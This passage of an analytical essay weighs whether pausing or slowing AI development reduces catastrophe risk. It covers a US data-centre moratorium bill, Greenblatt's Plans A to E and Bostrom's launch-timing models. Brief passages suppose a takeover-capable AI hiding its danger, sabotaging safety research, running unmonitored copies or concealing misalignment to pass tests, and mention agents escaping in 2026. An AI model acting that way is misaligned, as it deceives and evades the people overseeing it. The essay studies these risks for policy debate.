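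However, the bill does include the chip export restrictions he expected politicians to drop. It would ban sales of AI hardware to any country without similar protections, including China. A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* pointed out that, to qualify, a country's laws would have to address "existential risks" as well as workers and the environment. Leicht had mentioned the export ban in his essay but considered it inadequate, because supply chains could move over time and other countries could pool the chips they already had.

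The conditions attached to the ban are another problem. In a discussion of *Pausing isn't policy*, an Asterisk commenter asked why the United States should use its lead to make other countries adopt "a bundle of American labor and environmental priorities". A friendly country could lose access to chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety, and would then have a motive to find another supplier. A freeze on construction would also leave existing data centers running, where companies could continue to automate AI research.

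Since Congress has not passed the bill, nobody knows what a final version would leave out. Leicht's critic expects the national security establishment to oppose a one-country pause so strongly that the president would veto it or negotiate an international one instead. Leicht answers that this is unlikely, because security officials would have to be too weak to stop the pause altogether yet strong enough to delay it for months or years of talks. He also doubts that a movement able to win over 60 senators would fail to win over the president.

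In the same discussion, a defender of the pause argued that it would hardly pass unless people widely believed that AI could replace humanity, and that this belief would also create pressure for an international agreement. This is plausible after a frightening accident, but less so for a bill that draws its support from anger about electricity prices. The data center moratorium has since moved toward the mainstream among House Democrats, which Leicht did not expect. But it is still a construction freeze, and an international agreement looks no closer. In September, the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China had called even that milder campaign a "Cold War tactic".

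### Whether a one-country pause is worse than none

A one-country pause does the most damage if it stays in place while other countries pull ahead. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* predicts that Congress would repeal a moratorium under pressure from AI companies, their investors and people worried about China. A quick repeal would leave little time for the supply chain to move abroad, but also little time for safety research.

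Lifland would use the early pause he favors to show China that the United States was serious before the two countries negotiated. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Geoffrey Irving, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), proposes a similar plan for a single company, which would stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and start training again if others did not follow.

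If a pause of this kind failed, it might leave most of the conditions that Leicht values intact, because the companies would keep their staff and investors would know that the pause might end soon. But someone has to judge when it has failed, and Irving concedes that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence. The data center bill supports Leicht's fear on this point, since its moratorium would continue until Congress passed the required laws, whatever China did in the meantime. A coalition that formed to protect jobs and keep electricity cheap would have little reason to lift the moratorium just because a rival was catching up.

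Grace, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), still expects bad rules mostly to slow AI further. She thinks slowing AI too much matters very little compared with failing to stop dangerous AI, and she doubts that involving the public is very dangerous. Her reasoning works for rules that slow everyone down, but Leicht is concerned about rules that slow only one country.

Leicht's practical advice changed during 2026. In March he preferred to start with transparency rules and whistleblower protection, then build up independent audits, and finally add narrow measures to fix the problems the audits found. His critic asked what would happen if an audit showed a system was too dangerous to continue. By November Leicht expected American politicians to constrain AI soon, with or without an agreement with China. He thought that if nobody offered them a careful method, they would use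 a blunt one, such as shutting down a company or two or banning new model releases.

He therefore wants experts to prepare three tools for pacing AI development: limits on resources, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and limits on the speed of progress. This brings him closer to the position of his critic, who had argued that a movement against AI would exist anyway and that safety advocates should steer it.

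The slowdown that many supporters of pacing want is much milder than the pause Leicht attacked. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the July statement, says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Such a slowdown would be unlikely to ruin AI companies or drive the supply chain abroad. It would also give alignment research far less time than supporters of Plan A or a ban think it needs.

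## The case that delay helps only where catastrophe would be avoided anyway

Even a slowdown that avoided every danger on Bostrom's list could turn out to be useless. Extra time prevents a catastrophe only if humanity would have failed without it and succeeds with it. Some critics think that combination is rare, because slowdowns tend to happen, or to work, in worlds where they change nothing. (A *world*, in this kind of argument, is one of the ways the unknown facts about AI and politics might turn out.)

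Three separate claims can lead to this conclusion:

- The *difficulty claim* is that a delay is unnecessary if alignment is easy and insufficient if alignment is very hard.
- The *feasibility claim* is that only a careful world could manage to slow AI down, and a careful world would have coped anyway.
- The *survival claim* is that a delay may improve institutions or values, but that these matter only if humanity survives.

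### Too easy or too hard for delay to matter

In online debates about pausing AI, some people present the difficulty claim as a dilemma. Either a superintelligence will escape any control humans can devise, so slowing down only postpones catastrophe, or controlling it is ordinary engineering, so slowing down only postpones the benefits. This argument works only if the difficulty of control is unlikely to fall between these extremes.

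Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), written by Fin Moorhouse, contains a mathematical version of the argument. It starts with the example of a campaign to get a bill through a city council. If the council members are undecided, lobbying may well change the result, but if the mayor has already chosen a side and most members will follow, lobbying will probably achieve little. A campaigner who does not know which side the mayor chose might give the bill even odds in both cases, but lobbying is more worthwhile when the council is undecided.

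Moorhouse then uses a model by Carlo Leonardo Attubato in which a unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whatever the odds were to begin with. If *p* is the chance of success, a small extra effort raises it in proportion to

α × *p* × (1 − *p*),

where α measures how strongly effort shifts the odds. The gain is largest when *p* is 50% and disappears as *p* approaches 0 or 100%. If nobody knows *p*, the expected gain is

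α × [*m* × (1 − *m*) − *V*],

where *m* is the average of the possible values of *p*, and *V* is their variance, a measure of how widely they spread around that average. The wider the spread, the less anyone should expect from extra effort.

Suppose extra time would double the odds of survival. Someone who is sure that the chance of survival is 50% should expect it to rise to 67%, a gain of about 17 percentage points. Someone else thinks the chance is either 5% or 95%, with both equally likely. Doubling the odds would raise it from 5% to 9.5%, or from 95% to 97.4%, so the expected gain is only about 3.5 points. The second person should therefore value a delay much less, even though both put humanity's overall chance of survival at 50%.

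Moorhouse applies the model mainly to *flourishing*, meaning a future close to the best possible. He finds that uncertainty about its difficulty cuts the expected gain from effort by about 60%, a reduction he calls "real but modest". He guesses that the reduction is smaller for survival, because the evidence counts against both extremes of difficulty. Near misses with nuclear weapons show that survival is not guaranteed. Humanity could also survive if technology mostly stalled at its current level, since people already know how to live with that. A long enough slowdown would be one way to bring about such a stall.

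The model assumes that the same effort shifts the odds equally in every world, but Moorhouse warns that this often fails. The assumption is especially doubtful for long delays. If alignment takes eight years to solve and superintelligence is two years away, a one-year delay achieves nothing, but a ten-year delay could turn almost certain failure into success. Whether a world is "too hard" therefore depends on how long the delay is.

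Informed people disagree about where the real world lies on this scale. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* is close to the easy end, as she thought developers could already align GPT-4 quite well. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considered both ends plausible in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, writing that alignment might be trivial or "fiendishly hard" for AI of roughly human ability.

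That looks like the split on which the difficulty claim depends, but Karnofsky did not conclude that effort was wasted. In *Success without dignity*, he argued that we are in a world where things could go many ways and "marginal effort is most valuable". In *We're not ready* (2023), he thought the right amount of time to spend paused, or alternating between pauses and small steps forward, could plausibly be decades or more. If he is right, a six-month pause would probably be too short, which is a reason to want a longer slowdown or to prepare for several pauses.

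The forum essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that AI safety requires more person-years of work than the steam engine did, and probably fewer than the Apollo program. It guesses that researchers have done 10% to 20% of that work and, at the current rate, would not finish before superintelligence arrives. If so, a delay could give them the time they need. But all these figures are personal judgments, and a world where alignment is easy may look the same as one where it is hopeless for as long as misalignment stays hidden.

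The difficulty claim also applies to ambitious plans such as Plan A, the ten-year international slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* includes the objection that there "aren't enough worlds where this turns losses into wins", which he calls a strong one. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people who do alignment research with AI help are likely to settle on wrong answers. Even so, he thinks an attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop development completely, and that a full stop has a chance of working. If alignment is as hard as Soares expects, slower development does little by itself, but a ban could do much more because it does not require anyone to solve alignment first.

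### Adding up the worlds

The three claims are easier to judge once the possible worlds have numbers. The value of attempting a slowdown is the sum, over all possible worlds, of

probability of the world × chance the slowdown works there × risk it removes there.

Here is an invented example with three worlds. The last column is the product of each world's probability, the chance that the slowdown works, and the reduction in risk.

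| World | Probability | Risk of catastrophe without delay | Risk with delay | Chance the slowdown works | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 5% | 5% | 60% | 0 points |
| Middle | 30% | 60% | 30% | 30% | 2.7 points |
| Hard | 20% | 95% | 93% | 10% | 0.04 points |

Attempting a slowdown lowers the overall risk by 2.7 percentage points, from 39.5% to 36.8%, and almost all of that reduction comes from the middle world. The numbers also reflect the feasibility claim, since slowdowns succeed most often in the easy world, where they are least useful. Nearly three quarters of successful slowdowns happen there and prevent no catastrophe.

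The average chance of success is 41%. If the slowdown had that same chance in every world, the gain would be 3.9 points. Because a slowdown is more feasible where the problem is easier, the value of trying is a little under a third lower than that. This is a substantial reduction, but most of the case for a slowdown remains.

The zero in the first row matters because the easy world is the most likely and the one where a slowdown is easiest to get. In the middle world, the delay multiplies the odds of survival by 3.5. If it did the same in every world, as Attubato's model assumes, the risk would fall from 5% to 1.5% in the easy world and from 95% to 84% in the hard one. The total gain would be about 4 points. A critic who claims that delay is worthless in easy worlds has to show that more testing and research would not reduce the last few percentage points of risk there.

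In this example, an attempted pause fails 59% of the time. If each failure adds more than about 4.6 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, the attempt does more harm than good. A failed pause could add risk in the ways Leicht and Bostrom describe, such as by using up the lead of the most careful companies. In the hard world, a failure can add at most 5 points, because the risk is already 95%. If failure did harm only in the middle world, it would have to add about 13 points there to cancel the gain.

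A slowdown may also fail only in part. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers Plan A "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation", in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He thinks that strong transparency and checks on what other countries are doing would together achieve a good deal even if the rest of the plan fell short. An unsuccessful attempt might also help if, as Soares hopes, a failing Plan A led to a full stop. A table in which a slowdown either works or does not leaves out both possibilities.

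Governments might also slow AI down without any campaign. If they had a 20% chance of doing so in the middle world, and a campaign raised that to 30%, the campaign would deserve credit only for the extra 10 percentage points. It would then reduce risk in that world by 0.9 percentage points, not 2.7. This is the most defensible version of the "anyway" argument against campaigners, but it concerns the value of their campaign, not of the slowdown, which would remove the same amount of risk whoever brought it about.

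### Whether a careful world would have coped anyway

The feasibility claim depends on the idea that a society that handles one challenge well will tend to handle others well, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). For example, if people use AI to improve their collective reasoning, leaders should be less likely to mishandle the next problem through ignorance or manipulation. Moorhouse also expects civilizations that survive to be more competent than those that do not, and therefore more likely to flourish.

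An online exchange titled *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* applies the same idea to a pause. A pause needs many things to go right, but one participant argues that they go right together once the world becomes serious about pausing. For example, a world that keeps alignment research healthy during a pause is also more likely to catch secret projects. If five conditions each had a 70% chance and were independent, all five would hold only 17% of the time, but if a single fact, such as whether governments are serious, decided all five, they would all hold 70% of the time.

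This makes a pause look more achievable, but it also means that successful pauses would mostly occur under unusually capable governments, so a critic can ask whether those governments would have avoided catastrophe without one.

Even if careful worlds are more likely both to slow AI development and to avoid catastrophe, it doesn't follow that they would avoid it without slowing down. Careful drivers wear seat belts more often than reckless ones and would have fewer serious accidents even without them, but the belts still save some of their lives. In the same way, a careful world may survive because it slows down. If alignment research takes ten years, good judgment won't get it done in two, and may consist largely of recognizing how long the research will take and arranging to have that time.

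In the invented example, the risk of catastrophe is about 15% in worlds where the slowdown works and 52% where it fails. The critic is right that most of this 37-point difference would exist anyway, because the worlds that slow down are mostly easy ones. Comparing the two groups therefore overstates the slowdown's effect. Without the slowdown, the risk in the worlds where it works would have been about 22%, so it removes about 7 points. That is less than a fifth of the difference between the groups, but almost a third of the risk those worlds would have faced.

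Greenblatt's real estimates raise the same problem. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations with decreasing political will to reduce the risk that misaligned AI takes over. The researcher Charbel Raphael put Greenblatt's estimates for these situations in a table and added up the results.

| Situation | Effort and time for safety work | Probability | Risk of AI takeover |
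|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Strong international cooperation, about 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| Plan B | The US government secures 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
| Plan C | The leading company uses a lead of 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% |
| Plan D | A small team inside a company, with little support | 45% | 45% |
| Plan E | Almost no dedicated effort | 15% | 75% |

Weighted by probability, the total risk is about 38%. Safety work that helps only under Plan A could remove at most 0.35 percentage points of that, because Plan A is unlikely and already fairly safe. Plan D contributes about 20 points. The article therefore recommends concentrating on Plans C and D.

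That recommendation does not imply that bringing about Plan A would be useless. If a campaign moved 5 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the total risk would fall by 1.9 points, more than five times the most anyone could gain by perfecting Plan A where it was going to happen anyway. The feasibility claim counts only against efforts to help a world that is already careful, not against efforts to make a careless world careful.

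The figure of 1.9 points assumes that the extra effort and time cause the whole difference between 45% and 7%. Some of that difference may instead come from other advantages of a world where governments cooperate, such as better security or more honest companies. If so, a campaign that obtained the treaty without those advantages would achieve less.

The feasibility claim holds if a careful world has another way to avoid catastrophe that works as well as slowing down. For example, developers might be able to contain dangerous systems reliably, or safety research might go quickly once enough people worked on it. Critics who rely on the claim should be able to name such a method and explain why it would work without a slowdown. Saying that the world is sensible doesn't explain how it would avoid catastrophe.

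### Slowdowns that follow a scare

The feasibility claim also depends on slowdowns happening mainly where people are sensible, but they can happen where people are frightened, as OpenAI's pauses did in 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects fear to affect governments as well. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he believes the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. People now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous, but if progress is gradual, existing systems will make the danger visible, and an agreement would become more likely as the danger grew.

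This would make slowdowns more likely to work in the worlds where they are needed. In the invented example, suppose a slowdown has a 20% chance of working in the easy world, where little goes wrong, and a 60% chance in each of the others. The average chance of success is 40%, almost the same as before, but the gain doubles to 5.6 points. Trying would now do net harm only if a failed attempt added more than about 9.4 points of risk, up from 4.6.

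However, a scare is an unreliable sign of how dangerous a world is. An AI capable of taking over would have good reason not to frighten anyone first. It might quietly sabotage safety research inside the company that built it, or run unmonitored copies of itself. The incidents that make the news may come mostly from clumsier systems, which developers can still correct. Scares would then be common in middle worlds, where they help, but might not occur at all in the hardest worlds.

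Governments can also learn the wrong lesson from an incident. If they blame it on criminals or a rival country, they may decide they need more powerful AI sooner to defend themselves. A scare can produce a useful slowdown only if people see the AI itself as the danger, and see it early enough. Ord's argument also depends on gradual progress, which automated research could end.

It is therefore unclear whether slowdowns are more likely in safer worlds, where competent governments encourage them, or in more dangerous ones, where visible accidents do. Accidents in 2026 led one company to pause briefly, which is much less than the decade-long international slowdown that some advocates want.

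### Better institutions, if humanity survives to use them

A slowdown could also give people time to improve institutions and think harder about what future they want. The survival claim is that this benefit is worth little, because better institutions won't matter if everyone is dead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses a broader version as an objection to its own case for preparing early. According to this objection, other preparations won't matter if superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems better than people could beforehand. On this view, people should work only on alignment now and leave everything else for later.

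The simplest reply uses MacAskill's product *S* × *F*, where *S* is the chance of survival and *F* is the value of a surviving future as a share of the best feasible one. Suppose a slowdown leaves *S* at 50% but raises *F* from 10% to 14%. The expected value of the future then rises from 5% to 7%, the same gain as raising *S* from 50% to 70% with *F* still at 10%. A benefit that depends on survival therefore loses expected value only in proportion to the risk of catastrophe.

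Pessimists can apply the same calculation. If *S* is only 5%, raising *F* from 10% to 14% increases the expected value from 0.5% to 0.7%. The absolute gain is small, but it is still a 40% improvement, and a low *S* reduces the value of every other benefit that requires survival by the same factor.

The forum post *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* offers a better objection for pessimists. If catastrophe is very likely, the worlds that escape it will probably be strange ones. Perhaps someone used AI to seize power, terrorists destroyed the data centers, or civilization collapsed and lost most of its knowledge. Whatever saved humanity may also have destroyed the institutions that people spent the extra time improving. Work on flourishing is then harder to plan, as well as less likely to help.

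The same measure could even help in one surviving world and do harm in another. The post gives the example of shifting power from AI companies to governments. This might improve the future if humanity survived because governments responded unusually well to early warnings, but might make it worse if humanity survived because they blundered into a nuclear war that stopped AI development. A slowdown enforced by governments would shift power in this way, so someone who thinks survival is very unlikely has a reason to be unsure whether the slowdown's effect on *F* would be good.

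These difficulties are much smaller for people who think survival is likely, because most surviving worlds would then resemble the one they expected. With Forethought's figures of 80% for *S* and 10% for *F*, making the surviving future as good as possible would add 36 times as much expected value as removing all risk of catastrophe. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) also considers how hard *S* and *F* are to change and how many people already work on each, and concludes only that the two deserve comparable priority.

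The advice to leave everything to an aligned superintelligence is reasonable for some problems, such as drug discovery, where early work may soon look trivial beside what AI can do. It is poor advice for problems that could become permanent by the time the superintelligence arrives. If one company or politician controls the first aligned system, it may be too late for everyone else to negotiate a fair division of power. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that even if researchers solve alignment quickly, a halt would be needed to deal with concentrated power, misuse of AI and mass unemployment, because the difficulty of these problems is also uncertain.

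This changes what a slowdown is worth in easy worlds. In the original example, where *F* is 10% everywhere, the fall of 2.7 points in the risk of catastrophe adds about 0.27 points to the expected value of the future. If successful slowdowns in the easy world also raise *F* from 10% to 12%, that improvement adds about 0.57 points, because they happen with a probability of 30% and humanity survives in 95% of those cases. Most of the benefit then comes from the easy world, which contributed nothing before.

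A slowdown could also lower *F*. If successful slowdowns in the easy world reduced it from 10% to 9%, for instance because governments kept emergency powers they no longer needed, the loss would be about 0.29 points and would cancel the gain from better survival. With *F* at 80%, the gain from survival would be eight times as large, and a change of one or two points in *F* would matter much less. Whether a slowdown improves or damages institutions therefore matters most to people who expect a mediocre future.

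## The case that waiting carries its own risks

The calculations so far have compared launching advanced AI now with launching it more safely later, leaving out what happens in between. During a delay, people keep dying of cancer and old age, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilization before anyone launches advanced AI. A slowdown makes the outcome worse if these deaths and the risk of catastrophe outweigh the benefit of the extra safety work.

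Waiting carries state risks, which build up over time, while launching advanced AI carries a one-time transition risk. Even a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction adds up to almost 10% over a century. Launching sooner reduces the state risks but leaves less time for the careful preparation that reduces the transition risk, so the best time to launch depends on the size of each risk and on how fast the preparation works.

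### A rule for when to stop waiting

Damon Binder's 2021 model contains only these two risks. Each year there is some chance that humanity goes extinct for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. At any time, people can launch a superintelligence that either turns out to be aligned and ends all other dangers, or kills everyone. The chance of reaching the good outcome is therefore

chance of surviving until the launch × chance that the launch succeeds.

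Waiting to launch advanced AI lowers the chance that humanity survives until the launch, but raises the chance that the launch succeeds. According to Bostrom, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. Suppose a launch today has an 80% chance of success, and another year of work would raise that to 82%, a proportional improvement of 2.5%. It would be better to keep working if the background hazard is 1% a year, but to launch now if it is 3%.

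If safety work cuts the risk of a failed launch by 10% each year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, people should wait until the launch risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes around 29 years if it starts at 20%. A government that feared nuclear attack might put its own yearly chance of destruction at 1%, and by the same rule it would launch at a risk of about 9%. Governments that fear attack may therefore be willing to risk a launch much sooner than would be best for humanity.

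### The best date for people alive today

Bostrom uses the same kind of trade-off, but adopts the person-affecting view and counts the remaining years of people now alive. His basic model keeps his earlier life expectancies of 40 years without a launch and 1,400 years after a successful one. It has these quantities:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch. It is 1/40, or 2.5%.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch. It is 1/1,400.
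- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *g* is the share of the remaining launch risk that safety work removes each year.
- *r* is the same rate of progress in continuous form, −ln(1 − *g*). If *g* is 10%, *r* is about 0.105.
- *t* is the number of years until the launch, and *t*\* is its best value.

After *t* years, the launch risk has fallen to *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*), and a person's chance of still being alive is *e*^(−*m*₀*t*). The expected remaining life is

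*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*)) × 1/*m*₁.

The first term counts the years before the launch. The second counts the years after it, which a person gets only by living to see the launch and surviving it. At the best date, a slightly longer wait neither adds to *E* nor reduces it. Setting the derivative to zero and removing the common factors gives

*p*₀*e*^(−*rt*) × (*m*₀ + *r*) = *m*₀ − *m*₁,

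and solving for *t* gives

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

The line before the solution means that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). This rule depends on the current risk and not on the calendar, so running the model again a year later gives the same launch date. The model would keep postponing the launch forever, as one reader of the paper thought it would, only if safety work stopped reducing the risk.

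| Yearly safety progress | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, launching at once gives people now alive an average of 700 more years, because they have an even chance of getting 1,400 years or none. If they wait 9.4 years, about a fifth of them die first, but the launch risk falls to 19% and the average rises to about 910 years.

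The best wait is shorter when progress is very slow or very fast. If progress is 1% a year, the first year of waiting cuts a 50% risk by only half a percentage point. In that year 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting does more harm than good. If progress is 50% a year, waiting helps at first, but after four years little risk remains. At an initial risk of 50%, the best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when progress is between 7% and 8% a year. Below about 2.3% a year, no wait is worthwhile.

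When safety research is going badly, the model can favor launching a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone, which may seem perverse. But the model treats the speed of that research as fixed, and people can try to change it. If progress rose from 1% to 50% a year, the best achievable average would rise from 700 years to about 1,230. Someone who accepted the whole model would therefore have a much stronger reason to improve safety research than to hurry the launch.

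### Fast to the capability, slow to deploy

Bostrom's two-phase model separates the years before AGI from the pause before its wide deployment. In this model, safety work progresses fastest just after AGI arrives, then slows as the easy improvements run out.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, the yearly rate rises to 70% for about four months, then falls to 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and 2% from then on. If the risk starts at 50% and nobody can change when AGI arrives, the best plan is to pause for about 16 months between building AGI and launching it. If people can bring AGI forward, the best plan is to build it immediately and still pause for 16 months. The launch then comes 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed.

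Risk fell by almost half in the first 16 months with the real system, compared with less than a quarter in the five years before it. People launch after 6.3 years at a risk of about 20% on the slower schedule, and after 1.3 years at a risk of about 26% on the faster one. The extra five years lower the risk by about six percentage points, but almost 12% of people now alive die during them. This is why Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The argument does not hold at every level of risk. In the same scenario with an initial risk of 80%, the best launch date is 2.2 years after AGI would have arrived anyway.

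The advice depends on several assumptions that may not hold. Nobody has measured the burst of progress that Bostrom expects, because there has been no AGI to study. A finished system may also be dangerous before it is widely deployed. It could escape, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, or a company could use it to build a stronger system. In a version where Bostrom assumes that death rates double once AGI exists, the best pause is somewhat shorter.

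Hurrying is also easier than pausing, because companies in a race already hurry and may be unable to stop. If people brought AGI forward in this scenario and then failed to pause, the risk at launch would be 50%, and half of those now alive would survive. If they took the full five years and also failed to pause, the risk would be 39%, and about 54% of those now alive would live to see a successful launch. Hurrying without the pause is therefore worse than not hurrying, even on the person-affecting view.

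Bostrom also considers a plan with no fixed launch date. In this version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but researchers test it each time they cut its risk by another fifth. A system with an 80% risk of catastrophe fails a test 80% of the time. Developers launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after repeated failures, which does better than choosing a date in advance. But a system that hid its misalignment would pass too often, and developers would launch too soon.

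### Whether faster growth lowers the total risk

Background dangers may also change as technology advances, which could strengthen the case for speed. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) use a growth model to argue that if humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, faster progress would probably lower total risk or leave it unchanged, provided that governments regulate optimally.

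The argument begins with state risk, where the danger in any year depends only on the level of technology. A dangerous weapon may arrive at one level and a defense against it at a later one. If *X* is the yearly hazard added up over all future time, humanity's chance of surviving is *e*^(−*X*). Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, so *X* falls. If a dangerous stretch lasts ten years with a hazard of 1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of getting through it. At twice the speed, the stretch lasts five years and the chance is about 95%. If technology stopped permanently at a level with any danger, the risk would keep adding up and humanity would eventually die out.

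Policy can strengthen the effect. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should be willing to give up a larger share of their income for safety. If they expect faster growth, survival is worth more to them, so they should spend more on safety even before the growth arrives.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show that the argument fails if the hazard never falls quickly enough for *X* to be finite. In that case, catastrophe is certain in the long run, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference.

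A second failure occurs when safety policy improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast technology grows. In their example, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + *t*)². If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, *X* is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of survival. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, *X* is infinite and the chance is zero. In the faster case, policy fails to keep up with technology, which is what supporters of a slowdown fear will happen with AI.

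The argument can also fail if the danger is a transition risk, meaning that it comes from developing new technology. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to some power. If the power is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the time, so the total risk stays the same. If the power is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk, so the total risk doubles. A power above 1 means that experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another. This is plausible for automated AI research, because people may have no time to learn from one system before AI has built the next.

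The argument therefore makes a stronger case against staying permanently at a dangerous level of technology than for advancing AI faster now. It also treats technology as a single quantity, but most other technologies could keep advancing during an AI slowdown. If biotechnology kept making pandemics easier to cause, slowing AI could delay defenses against them. But the background danger might fall during the slowdown if vaccines and better monitoring arrived without advanced AI.

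In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom says the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. People who already live comfortably gain little from becoming much richer, so they should not accept much risk for it. But if AI also reduces death rates, the total risk worth accepting rises greatly. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, Jones's model has a power of 1, so faster growth does not directly change the total risk.

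### How much depends on a longer life

Critics of Bostrom's paper called the 1,400-year lifespan arbitrary, and he agreed that he had chosen it somewhat arbitrarily. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, raising the lifespan to a million years shortens the wait given by the formula only from 9.4 years to 9.1. One critic had thought that such a long lifespan would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. A longer lifespan means that people lose more by dying before the launch, but they also lose more if hurrying spoils it.

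Assuming a smaller benefit lengthens the wait much more. If a successful launch raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the wait would grow from 9.4 years to about 19.5. With an initial risk of 20%, it would grow from eight months to almost 11 years. The case for hurrying therefore depends on AI being able to slow or reverse aging, and curing a few diseases would not be enough.

Critics also doubted that everyone would share the benefits. If half of humanity received the full 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the wait of 9.4 years would hardly change. If only one person in a hundred received the full 1,400, the wait would rise to about 22 years. Others pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death, since whoever controlled superintelligence might keep people in inescapable servitude. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the wait would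 be about 16 years.

How long to wait also depends on how soon people expect to die. Someone with 10 years left should want to launch after about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that policies that give priority to the worst off should favor an earlier launch, because the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds.

Medical progress without superintelligence would weaken this argument. If it raised average remaining life to 400 years, the wait would grow from 9.4 years to about 32. In Bostrom's two-phase scenario with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause lengthens from 16 months to 6.3 years if death rates fall to the level expected after a successful launch. A reader objected that Bostrom treated his other assumptions elaborately but never estimated how likely such medical progress was. Bostrom replied that longevity research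 had been slow. He thought existing methods might already preserve bodies or brains well enough for later revival, but hardly anyone uses them.

Other value judgments also change the result. With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the basic wait is eight months. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, they should launch immediately. Adding moderate risk aversion makes the wait 1.1 years. Bostrom advises readers not to focus on the exact numbers, which depend heavily on these judgments.

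### Progress that comes all at once

The basic model assumes that every year of safety work removes the same share of the remaining risk. Research may instead achieve little for years and then produce a solution. Suppose the launch risk stays at 50% for eight years and then drops to 5%. Launching immediately gives people now alive an average of 700 more years. Waiting four years gives about 640, because people die during the wait and the launch is no safer. Waiting eight years gives about 1,100.

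In this case, a pause that is too short is worse than no pause, even though a longer one is the best choice. Setting the length of a pause in advance is also risky, since nobody knows when a solution will arrive.

### Objections to counting only people now alive

Most of Bostrom's critics reject the person-affecting view itself, which he does not fully endorse either. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that a count of life-years leaves out things existing people want, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Another critic argued that earlier generations who followed Bostrom's reasoning would have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality.

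Bostrom replied that although concern for children favors waiting, concern for aging parents favors speed. He also thinks governments act more as if they serve their existing citizens than all possible future people. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as the living are happy.

Another objection starts from Bostrom's definition of risk, which can be read as the share of people a launch would be expected to kill. In his simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Anyone with even a slight concern for future generations should find the first worse, because it will probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that the model shows which choices lengthen average life,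 not which are acceptable, and that actively killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance.

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and he doubts that many people would accept a 20% or even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. If he is right, the model overstates how much risk people want to take. Bostrom told other critics that analyzing the consequences of a choice is separate from deciding who should make it, as when a doctor explains the odds and the patient decides. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but no one has asked the world's population whether it accepts the risk.

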